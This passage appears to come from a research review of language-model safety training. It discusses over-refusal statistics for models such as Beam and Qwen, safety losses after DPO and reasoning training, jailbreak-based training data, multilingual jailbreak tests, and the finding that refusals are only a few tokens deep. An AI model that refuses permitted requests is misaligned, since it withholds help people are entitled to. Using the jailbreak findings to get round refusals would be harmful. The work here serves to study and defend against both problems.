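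Lambert and colleagues found that harmless prompts resembling unsafe ones helped prevent over-refusal in Tülu 3. Some came from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should not comply. The version used for Tülu 3 has 10,983 prompts and covers incomplete and unanswerable requests as well as unsafe ones. In the earlier WildJailbreak experiment, adding harmless prompts of this kind removed nearly all of the over-refusal with little loss of safety.

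### Over-refusal in current open models

Over-refusal is still common. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, so it failed to comply with almost one harmless request in five. Reflection AI says the 88.9% is the highest such rate among open-weight models on the Pareto front. By definition, any other open-weight model on that front must comply with more harmless requests, so Beam is at the cautious end.

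The Qwen 3.5 models complied with 78% to 84% of harmless prompts in *SSP-Bench* (2026). That is close to Beam's figure, but the prompts were different, so the scores don't show which model refuses more. Even within one benchmark, rankings can depend on the prompts. When *SSP-Bench* generated new ones, GPT-4o fell from third place to ninth and Grok 4 rose from sixth to third. The Qwen models stayed in the same range.

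### Less correct answers

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found in *HRLAIF*, a study at the Chinese company Tencent, that AI feedback can also make answers less correct. They started with a version of Llama 2 13B they had further trained in Chinese and English. GPT-3.5 compared nine answers to each of 18,500 prompts, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model and then the assistant.

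Human evaluators compared each answer to 240 prompts with one from the model before reinforcement learning. They separately marked whether the answer was satisfactory, which required it to be honest, harmless and helpful.

| Model | Satisfactory answers | Preference win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Basic AI feedback | 58.3% | 58.1% |
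| Basic AI feedback, trained for longer | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Hybrid AI feedback | 65.0% | 56.9% |

People preferred the answers from the model trained on basic AI feedback, even though fewer of them were satisfactory. The model learned to write more detailed explanations, which improved answers that were already correct but also introduced mistakes. In one example, it gave the right next line of a classical Chinese poem and then added an inaccurate description of the poem.

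GPT-3.5's labels explain much of this. They matched human labels on 78% of pairs for open questions, but only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would match on 50%. The reward model therefore learned little about which answers were correct.

The hybrid method, HRLAIF, checks correctness before style:

1. GPT-3.5 compares each final answer with a known correct one.
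2. Every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and pairs of wrong answers get no label.
3. GPT-3.5 compares the reasoning only among correct answers.

Accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple-choice questions. After 360 training steps, the average score on four ability benchmarks was 47.3, the same as before training, while basic feedback had lowered it to 39.4. The human results are weaker evidence for the repair, because the gain from 62.9% to 65.0% amounts to only five of 240 prompts. With longer training, models lost ability under both methods.

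Most of this loss came from bad labels for helpfulness, so AI feedback was more responsible for it than safety training. HRLAIF also included safety data, and Li and colleagues tested how those data affected the model's abilities. They found 1,000 prompts that drew harmful answers from the model and had it rewrite the answers to be harmless. Adding these pairs of answers lowered the best rate of toxic answers from 0.61% to 0.31% and the best average ability score from 47.8 to 47.5. Li and colleagues see "a certain tension" between helpfulness and harmlessness, but a difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance.

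### The safety tax on reasoning models

The largest reported losses are in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen, on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs (passes over the data). They tried two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with the same short reasoning followed by a refusal. SafeChain has long reasoning written by a DeepSeek model.

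The table shows average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but made the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. Huang and colleagues conclude that there seems to be "an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training.

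Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define this safety tax as

$$\mathcal{T} = \max\big(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\big)$$

where $J_r$ is average performance on harmless reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ is the model before safety training and $\theta$ is the model afterwards. For DirectRefusal, the tax is 30.9 percentage points. The formula measures a loss without identifying its cause. It also counts gains as zero, so random variation between tests can produce a small average tax even if training has no effect.

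Calling the trade-off "unavoidable" is too strong. Huang and colleagues trained on safety examples alone, whereas Tülu 3 was trained on safety examples mixed with a much larger set of ordinary tasks. Five epochs of training on identical short reasoning may also have taught the model to stop reasoning. Nor did reasoning losses always come with safety gains. With LIMO-32B, another reasoning model, SafeChain lowered accuracy on GPQA, a science test, from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

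### How much of the cost comes from the data

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the safety tax comes from training on text unlike the model's own. They had s1.1-7B rewrite the reasoning and answers in three safety datasets in its own words. If a rewrite ran too long or commented on the task instead of doing it, they kept the original text. They then compared SFT on the original and rewritten datasets. Before safety training, the model's average reasoning accuracy was 57.8%, and 38.3% of its answers to harmful prompts were safe.

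| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safe answers, original data | Safe answers, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

For DirectRefusal, rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy but made the model somewhat less safe, mostly on WildJailbreak prompts, where the share of safe answers fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. For R1-ACT, it recovered about 21 points of accuracy without changing the average safety score. The data therefore account for much of the lost accuracy, although even the best version remained 9 points below the original model. These runs also used only safety data. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, so much of the training may have been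 unnecessary.

Sun and colleagues trained on safety and reasoning tasks together, using reinforcement learning. They also changed how the two kinds of task affect the model. Each training step computes a gradient for safety, $g_s$, and one for reasoning, $g_r$, which give the direction in which to adjust the parameters for each aim. If the two conflict, their method replaces the safety gradient with

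$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

When the safety gradient $g_s$ conflicts with the reasoning gradient $g_r$, the method removes the part of $g_s$ that would undo progress on reasoning. For example, if $g_s = (3,-1)$ and $g_r = (0,2)$, the new safety gradient is $(3,0)$. If the gradients don't conflict, $g_s$ stays the same.

They applied the method to reasoning models that DeepSeek had built on Qwen. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models did slightly better on those five tests than before. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, but the other two sizes had no such drop. Without the gradient correction, the 7-billion-parameter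 model scored only 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench and 2.5 points lower on a mathematics test, so mixed training was probably the main reason its average held up.

Keeping the ability to reason did not prevent over-refusal. Sun and colleagues compared several ways of training the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Safety training | Harmless requests refused | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
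| None | 5% | 52% |
| SafeChain | 2% | 59% |
| R1-ACT | 49% | 79% |
| STAR-1 | 35% | 94% |
| SAVeR², no harmless lookalikes | 48% | 99% |
| SAVeR², with harmless lookalikes | 22% | 96% |

The version that kept its reasoning ability appears to be the one that refused 48% of harmless requests, because their safety scores match. Adding harmless requests that look harmful to the training data cut that rate by more than half and lowered the safety score by about 3 points. Some of the added requests resembled the test, since both used the FalseReject dataset, but refusals also fell on XSTest, from 42% to 10%. STAR-1 was both safer than R1-ACT and less likely to refuse harmless requests, so the trade-off between safety and helpfulness isn't fixed.

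The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model answers harmless prompts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts, changing only the answers to the harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts when the training refusals gave a stock apology followed by reasons, 71% when they gave the reasons alone, and 80% when the reasons named the specific request.

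The stock phrase seems to teach the model to react to alarming words. Removing it reduced safety slightly. Compliance with one set of malicious requests rose from 2% to 6%, but average results on four harder safety benchmarks were almost the same. Changing the loss can also reduce over-refusal. Suan over-refused less than DPO but gave more harmful answers.

### Model size

A larger model may be better at telling a harmful request from a harmless one that looks similar. Reflection AI compared 100- and 501-billion-parameter versions of the model it uses for safety training, both trained on the same data. The larger version's over-refusal rate was 48.7% lower in relative terms, but its success rate on harmful requests was also 3.1% lower. Size therefore seems to have reduced the trade-off between safety and over-refusal without removing it. This is one comparison, on an early version of the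 company's test.

Size matters less for general ability. Tülu 3 and LLaMA kept their general ability with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while DirectRefusal badly damaged it in a model with 32 billion. The Constitutional AI experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3-8B also had opposite effects on helpfulness, although the models were about the same size. A small model trained on suitable data can therefore avoid this loss, which poor data can still cause in a larger one.

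### What the tests count as a cost

When a benchmark counts refusals as wrong answers, a model's caution can look like a lack of knowledge. Reflection AI scored Beam this way on advanced biology questions. Beam refused 4.9% of the time and scored 37.9%, or 39.8% when refusals are excluded.

Like unsafe rates, over-refusal scores for closed models can partly reflect the provider's filters. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 7,664 prompts. Anthropic's input filter blocked 794 of them, and the model itself refused 790. The benchmarks had labelled 517 of the blocked prompts harmless. The study also found that older over-refusal tests were close to saturated for the models it examined. A low score on an older test may therefore be weak evidence about harder cases.

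These problems can make the trade-off look larger or smaller, but they don't account for the biggest effects. For example, the way a judge classifies refusals doesn't explain a fall in reasoning accuracy from 63.4% to 32.5%.

### Where the aims themselves conflict

A model can in principle do well on ordinary requests and still refuse harmful ones, and Tülu 3's results fit this.

The conflict between helpfulness and safety is harder to avoid when harmless and malicious users send exactly the same words, because no training can teach a model to tell them apart from identical text. Suppose 1 in 100 people who ask a certain question about poisons intends harm. Answering the question helps that person, but refusing fails the other 99. A partial answer may be a good compromise.

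*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small Llama, Apertus and Gemma models on harmless OR-Bench prompts, with and without statements of legal authority placed before them. All the models refused significantly more often with the statements, in all three languages tested. Someone working for a court may have a good reason to ask about a crime, but anyone can claim to work for one, and jailbreaks often use similar claims. Training a model to accept such claims would help attackers as well as legitimate users, unless the developer can check who is asking.

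## How later training stages weaken safety

Training for helpfulness or reasoning can undo some of the safety a model learned earlier. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both learn to refuse harmful requests during SFT, and their published checkpoints show how much of that safety remains after the later stages.

### Tülu 3

Tülu 3 became less safe after SFT, mostly during DPO. The table shows results from Lambert and colleagues, with higher scores being better.

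| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, WildJailbreak | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| 70B, WildJailbreak | 88.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| 405B, average of six safety tests | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO accounted for 5.6 of the 7.9 points that the smallest model lost on WildJailbreak, and for nearly all of the 70-billion-parameter model's loss. Reinforcement learning had a smaller and less consistent effect. It rewarded only correct mathematics and precise instruction-following, so any change in safety was a side effect.

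The smallest model's average over all six safety tests also fell, from 93.1 after SFT to 85.5 at the end, though it stayed well above the 75.2 scored by Meta's own assistant, which started from the same base model. DPO also brought large gains in chat. It raised the 405-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 30.4 to 49.8 while lowering its safety score by about two points.

### Olmo 3

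Latif and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at each stage of its two main branches, Instruct and Think. The first two numeric columns show the share of final answers that Claude Haiku judged unsafe. The last column shows how often SORRY-Bench's own judge found that the model fulfilled a request.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
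| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |

SFT produced most of the improvement over the base model. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches, on both benchmarks and with both judges. Reinforcement learning reversed this increase on SORRY-Bench for the Think branch, but on AILuminate the rate remained above its SFT level in both branches.

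Some of these differences are too small to interpret. On SORRY-Bench, 3.0% is 13 of 436 answers and 3.9% is 17. When Latif and colleagues ran the Instruct SFT checkpoint a second time, its rate was 3.9%, the same as the final model's. The increase on AILuminate is more convincing, because the second run gave 5.4%, still far below the final model's 9.8%. SORRY-Bench's own judge also recorded a rise of about ten points, while the two SFT runs differed by half a point. That judge counts answers to some requests that Haiku may consider harmless, such as requests for legal advice, which could explain part of the gap between the two judges.

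The final Think model was less safe than the final Instruct model by 3.7 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. The two branches also had different training data and objectives, so this gap doesn't show that learning to reason made Think less safe. Latif and colleagues let Think write up to 12,000 tokens and Instruct only 1,024, which may also have affected the comparison. The published checkpoints can't show why DPO raised the unsafe rate, because each stage changed both the data and the training method.

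### Thinking on and off in Qwen3

Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because users can switch its reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues tested four model sizes in both modes and again judged the final answers. The last column compares only the prompts that the model answered both times.

| Size | Unsafe, thinking off | Unsafe, thinking on | Difference on shared prompts |
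|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.2 points |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.2 points |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.2 points |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 points |

The difference for the largest model was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). When the researchers also counted harmful content in the visible reasoning, the increases ranged from 5.2 to 13.4 points. Some increase was almost inevitable by that measure, because reasoning adds a second piece of text that can be unsafe.

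The two modes use identical weights, so comparing them measures the effect of reasoning before an answer, not the effect of a training stage. The paper's claim that reasoning training broadly reduces safety therefore goes further than its evidence. Its results for other small models are mixed. On AILuminate, two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters gave unsafe answers about 55% of the time, compared with 10.8% for an ordinary Qwen assistant of that size. But the reasoning model VibeThinker-3B gave unsafe answers less often (18.3%) than the ordinary Llama 3.2 3B (21.8%).

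### Preference data that leave safety unchanged

Preference training doesn't always weaken safety. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train the same SFT model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, on each of 14 datasets separately, so the differences in results come mainly from the data. The table shows some of the results.

| Preference data | Who chose | Pairs | Safety score |
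|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 91.8 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | People | 158,530 | 93.1 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 93.1 |
| UltraFeedback, detailed grades | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 91.9 |
| UltraFeedback, ShareGPT prompts only | GPT-4 | 19,948 | 87.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | People | 20,465 | 67.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | People | 34,269 | 58.1 |

Training on the full UltraFeedback dataset left the safety score almost unchanged, even though harmlessness was not one of its grading criteria. Training on only its ShareGPT prompts lowered the score by 4.3 points. The same grader applied the same criteria to both, so the choice of prompts seems to matter. But models trained on most of the other subsets also scored slightly below the one trained on the full dataset (89.9 for UltraChat prompts), so part of the drop may come from using less data.

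Training on Chatbot Arena data weakened safety far more. Its labels are votes by website visitors who compare two models' answers, and Ivison and colleagues suggest that these visitors generally preferred more toxic answers. The visitors may also have preferred answers that complied with their requests. Human labels can therefore weaken safety much more than AI labels.

The training algorithm mattered for safety only with the worst data, the 2023 Chatbot Arena votes, where the model scored 79.4 on safety after PPO and 67.3 after DPO. On the other four datasets tested with both methods, the scores differed by less than one point. PPO's average safety advantage of 2.3 points therefore comes entirely from Chatbot Arena.

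A flat safety score can still hide a loss of refusals. The score averages ToxiGen, which tests whether a model writes hateful text about particular groups, and XSTest, which includes 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests. Ivison and colleagues scored XSTest with

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + b + m}$$

where $h$ is the number of harmful requests the model refuses, $b$ the number of harmless requests it refuses, and $m$ the number of harmful requests it fails to refuse. Suppose a model refuses 190 harmful and 40 harmless requests before DPO, and 170 harmful and 10 harmless ones afterwards. It now complies with 20 more harmful requests, but its score rises from 0.88 to 0.89 because it over-refuses less. UltraFeedback could have had a similar effect on Tülu 2, making it more compliant with both kinds of request.

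### Refusals lost during unrelated training

Refusals alone can fall sharply, as Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found with the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They tested whether the last text in a model's pretraining affects how well it keeps its refusals later. They copied an early checkpoint, trained on about 49 billion tokens, and trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of one kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions, much like the material that Constitutional AI generates.

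All the copies then went through the same SFT, which included some refusals, and the same later training. The researchers measured the loss as

$$E = R_{\mathrm{SFT}} - R_{\mathrm{later}}$$

where $R$ is the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses. After SFT, the web-text copy refused 89.5% and the safety-text copy 88.2%. The table shows how many percentage points each then lost, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

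| Later training | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on a number puzzle | 18.2 | 10.5 |

The arithmetic results are the most surprising. The training rewarded only correct answers to number problems and included no harmful requests or preference labels, yet the model refused harmful requests less often afterward. Both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, so learning less does not explain why the copy trained on safety text kept refusing.

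The safety text gave more protection when it came last. When the researchers trained one copy on safety text and then on filtered web text, DPO removed an average of 35.9 points, compared with 20.9 in the opposite order. General writing about values and AI governance gave no consistent protection, although it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text.

These losses are much larger than Tülu 3's, probably in part because the model had been trained on so little text. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a checkpoint trained on about 4 trillion tokens. After DPO on UltraFeedback, its web-text copy still refused about 85% of harmful requests on average, so it lost at most about 15 points. The final window of safety text, now a tiny share of all the pretraining data, made almost no difference.

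The protection at the early checkpoint covered refusals in general, not only refusals of harmful requests. On OR-Bench's harmless requests, the safety-text copy kept 13.5 points more of its refusals than the web-text copy did, an advantage at least as large as on any set of harmful requests. WildGuard's harmfulness ratings differed little between the two copies' answers. Lu and colleagues' method therefore preserved refusals but didn't help the model decide which requests to refuse.

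UltraFeedback weakened safety more than Chatbot Arena did here, the reverse of what Ivison and colleagues found. The Chatbot Arena run was only about a third as long, and the two teams also used different models and measures of safety. Neither dataset seems to have a consistent effect on safety.

### Ordinary examples in Tülu 3's SFT data

Data that seems harmless can also weaken safety during SFT, while the model is still learning to refuse. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing part of Tülu 3's SFT data. They selected examples for removal if training on them would change a model in the same direction as training on unsafe answers, regardless of their content.

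The researchers used a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, to calculate gradients for all 939,343 SFT examples and for 43,469 unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. They compressed the gradient in each layer $\ell$ to two short vectors, $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$, and measured the similarity between a training example $a$ and an unsafe answer $b$ as

$$s(a,b) = \sum_{\ell} \big(u_\ell(a)\cdot u_\ell(b)\big)\big(v_\ell(a)\cdot v_\ell(b)\big)$$

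A high score means both would push the weights in a similar direction. Using only the last four blocks of the network made the method fast enough to process the whole dataset in about an hour on eight graphics processors.

The researchers removed the 20% of examples most similar to the unsafe answers and called the remaining dataset SafeTulu. They trained four models on it and attacked them with an automated method that searches for text to add to a harmful request. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over three training runs. For comparison, they also removed 20% at random and, separately, the 20% that a language model judged least safe.

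| Model | All data | Random removal | Removal by judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu did best on every model. The paper's headline 22% reduction is relative and comes from Qwen, whose rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell by 4.7 points, but random removal alone lowered it by 2.0. SafeTulu also lowered the success rate of a multi-turn attack by 3 to 7 points on each model. Over-refusal and general ability changed little, so the models did not become safer just by refusing more.

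The judge's poor results on the three smaller models suggest the damaging examples don't look harmful. Reddy and colleagues found that the removed mathematics examples more often contained failed attempts to run code, and that the removed tasks from one synthetic dataset were more often simple requests to write a Python function. They suggest that direct, immediately helpful answers may teach a general habit of compliance. But they call these patterns suggestive and did not test them by removing only one type of example.

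The filter also removed about 40% of the examples from Tülu 3's two main safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. Some were blunt refusals, which a person looking for harmful training data would probably have kept. As the filter removed more data, the attack success rate for Llama 3.2 1B eventually rose, reaching 39.0% with 40% of all the data gone. This was slightly above its rate with the full dataset, perhaps because the filter had by then removed too many useful refusals.

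### What best explains the losses

One explanation is that preference labels ignore harm. The Chatbot Arena results support this, as does Llama 3's loss of safety after DPO on helpfulness pairs alone. But it doesn't explain why reinforcement learning on arithmetic, which used no preference labels, also removed refusals.

The preference data may also contain too few safety pairs. DPO can make a model much safer when the pairs are about safety, so the algorithm isn't the problem. Anthropic's data, which include many harmlessness comparisons, slightly improved Tülu 2's safety score. But adding safety prompts is not always enough. Olmo 3 Think's unsafe rate rose during DPO even though its preference data included some, perhaps because the labels depended only on which model wrote the answer.

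The third possibility is that harmless training data reinforce compliance so consistently that the model becomes less likely to refuse any request. This fits the arithmetic results and SafeTulu, as well as the loss of refusals on harmless requests in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Forgetting would produce much the same results, because a model that isn't trained on refusals may become less likely to refuse, whatever else it learns. The amount of change in the weights doesn't show which explanation is correct. DPO changed the weights of the web-text and safety-text copies by almost exactly the same amount, but one lost more refusals than the other.

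The evidence points to a combination of these causes. Almost any later training can weaken refusals somewhat, especially in a small model with little pretraining, and labels that favour harmful answers make the loss much worse. Researchers could test this directly with Tülu 3's published checkpoints by repeating DPO from the same SFT model, once with the original pairs, once with all harmful prompts removed, and once with those prompts relabelled for safety. If safety fell just as much without the harmful prompts, bad labels could not be the main cause.

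### Restoring safety after reasoning training

A developer can also try to repair the damage afterwards. Latif and colleagues did this with VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5 3B. Their method, ESPG, needs only 30 training prompts, half of them harmful. It uses evolution strategies, which improve a model by trying random changes to its weights:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise to the weights of each.
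2. Have each copy answer ten prompts, with a safety instruction in the system prompt.
3. Have Claude Opus grade the responses.
4. Move the model's weights towards the changes that earned higher grades.

The safety instruction makes some good responses more likely, which gives the method something to reward. The researchers left it out of the final test, because users of an open model may not include it. For a harmful prompt, the reward is

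$$r = 0.75\,\frac{5-g_{\mathrm{ans}}}{4} + 0.25\,\frac{5-g_{\mathrm{tr}}}{4}$$

where $g_{\mathrm{ans}}$ and $g_{\mathrm{tr}}$ grade the answer and the visible reasoning from 1 (no harmful help) to 5 (complete harmful help). A response that refuses after working out full instructions in its reasoning therefore gets 0.75. Harmless prompts earn a higher reward for a more helpful answer, and a response with no final answer gets nothing.

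The update also pulls the model back towards its original weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\hat g_t - \alpha\lambda\,(\theta_t - \theta_0)$$

Here $\hat g_t$ is the direction found from the 30 copies, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull. With the researchers' settings, each step reverses 0.5% of the distance the model has moved so far, which limits how far random noise can move the weights.

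The researchers tested each version on 200 mathematics problems and on 200 harmful prompts, collecting eight responses to each harmful prompt. They compared ESPG with evolution strategies without the pull and with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

| Version | Unsafe responses | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.5% | not reported |
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
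| Evolution strategies without the pull | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| ESPG | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |

ESPG reduced the unsafe rate to about that of the model VibeThinker was built on, but led to one extra wrong answer in mathematics. The pull towards the original weights seems to have helped, because the version without it used the same prompts and settings. The comparison with GRPO is less fair because GRPO trained on 1,000 different prompts but generated only about a fifth as many responses.

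Latif and colleagues trained each version only once, and they had already used the test prompts to check earlier attempts. Another weakness is that they used the same judge for training and testing, although fulfilled requests also fell, from 38.5% to 19.0%, when scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge. The settings for those two figures may not have matched exactly. The researchers did not separately test for over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from refusing more requests of every kind.

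## Whether safety survives jailbreaks and further fine-tuning

A model that refuses plain harmful requests in English may still comply if someone disguises the request, translates it, or changes the model's weights. People can try disguised or translated requests on any chatbot. Changing the weights is a particular problem for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain a downloaded model, while a company that keeps its weights private can check or block fine-tuning.

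A model that does well on one of these tests may do poorly on another. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested Apertus 1.5 8B on harmful requests adapted to dozens of languages and cultures. The model gave harmful answers to 1.8% of these requests, but to 24.6% of requests of the same kind placed inside a jailbreak.

### Training on jailbreaks

The most direct defence against jailbreaks is to train on them. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* found about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics in real conversations with chatbots and used language models to combine these tactics into new prompts. GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals. The paper's experiment with Llama 2 7B, described earlier, also included tests on direct requests from HarmBench and on "Do Anything Now" prompts, an older family of human-written jailbreaks. The table shows attack success rates on these and on WildJailbreak's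 own test set.

| Safety data added | Direct requests | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| Older public datasets | 66.0% | 67.7% | 27.3% |
| WildJailbreak, direct requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| WildJailbreak, jailbreaks only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| WildJailbreak, both | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% |

A model trained to refuse direct harmful requests still complied with most jailbreaks, and one trained only on jailbreaks complied with a fifth of direct requests. Compliance was low on both only when the training data included both. The full mixture caused little loss of general ability, as the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 75.9% to 74.6% and the MT-Bench score rose from 5.84 to 6.29.

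The 1.7% is probably too low, because the same method produced the training and test jailbreaks. The 14.0% is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks, but those prompts were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who can keep trying new prompts against the trained model should succeed more often.

### Other languages

*Multilingual Constitutional AI* (Bevan, 2024) applied self-critique in eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Filipino. A version of Mistral-Nemo 12B with its refusals removed answered harmful prompts, then revised its answers following Anthropic's principles, translated into each language. Bevan trained the Mistral-Nemo base model on the results, mixed with ordinary preference data, and had GPT-4o judge the trained model's answers to 600 held-out prompts.

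| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Baseline without safety data | 31% |
| Mistral's own assistant | 25% |
| Critiques and revisions | 25% |
| Revisions without critiques | 14% |

Skipping the critique worked better, although Anthropic had found critiques useful in small models. Bevan suspects poor data is the reason, since stray comments such as "here's the revised response" were more common in the version with critiques. The baseline appears to have had only SFT, while the two Constitutional AI models also went through DPO, so DPO may explain some of the gain. Bevan did not compare against an English-only version or test helpfulness.

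Neuwinger and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. Language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, so the researchers had a model replace the harmful words with labelled gaps, translated the harmless template, and filled the gaps in the new language. They also filled the same gaps with harmless words to create matching prompts that a model should answer.

English results were a poor guide to results in other languages. Olmo 3.1 32B gave no harmful answers to the original HarmBench requests in English, but its harmful-answer rate was 13.7% across translated versions. Llama 3.3 70B's rate was lower in translation, at 5.3% compared with 13.0% in English.

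They then trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on the new data, first with SFT and then with DPO. For DPO, they used pairs of the model's own answers, the kind of pairs that worked best in *More is Less*.

| Test | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, multilingual HarmBench | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Matching harmless requests refused | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| OR-Bench requests refused | 52.5% | 26.4% | 49.8% |
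| Knowledge, MMLU | 67.1 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| School mathematics, GSM8K | 83.0 | 75.6 | 76.2 |

The safety gain is large, and other experiments in the study showed similar gains in languages missing from the training data. But Olmo 3 also refused about seven times as many of the matching harmless requests as before. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. The older Apertus 8B improved on both measures, with its rate of harmful answers falling from 10.3% to 1.4% and its refusals of matching harmless requests from 10.3% to 6.3%, but its mathematics score dropped by 12 points. Neuwinger and colleagues think the general instructions in their training mix may explain this drop.

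### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. They call this shallow safety alignment and argue that it explains why many attacks succeed.

To measure it, they took 330 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer. At every position $k$ in the answer, they compared the next-token predictions of a safety-trained assistant with those of its base model:

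$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before token $k$. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once a harmful answer has begun, the assistant continues it much as the base model would.

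The opening words of an answer also largely determine whether a model refuses. The Llama 2 7B base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model anything deeper than opening with a refusal. The example answers people write don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. During reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful continuation for the reward model to penalise.

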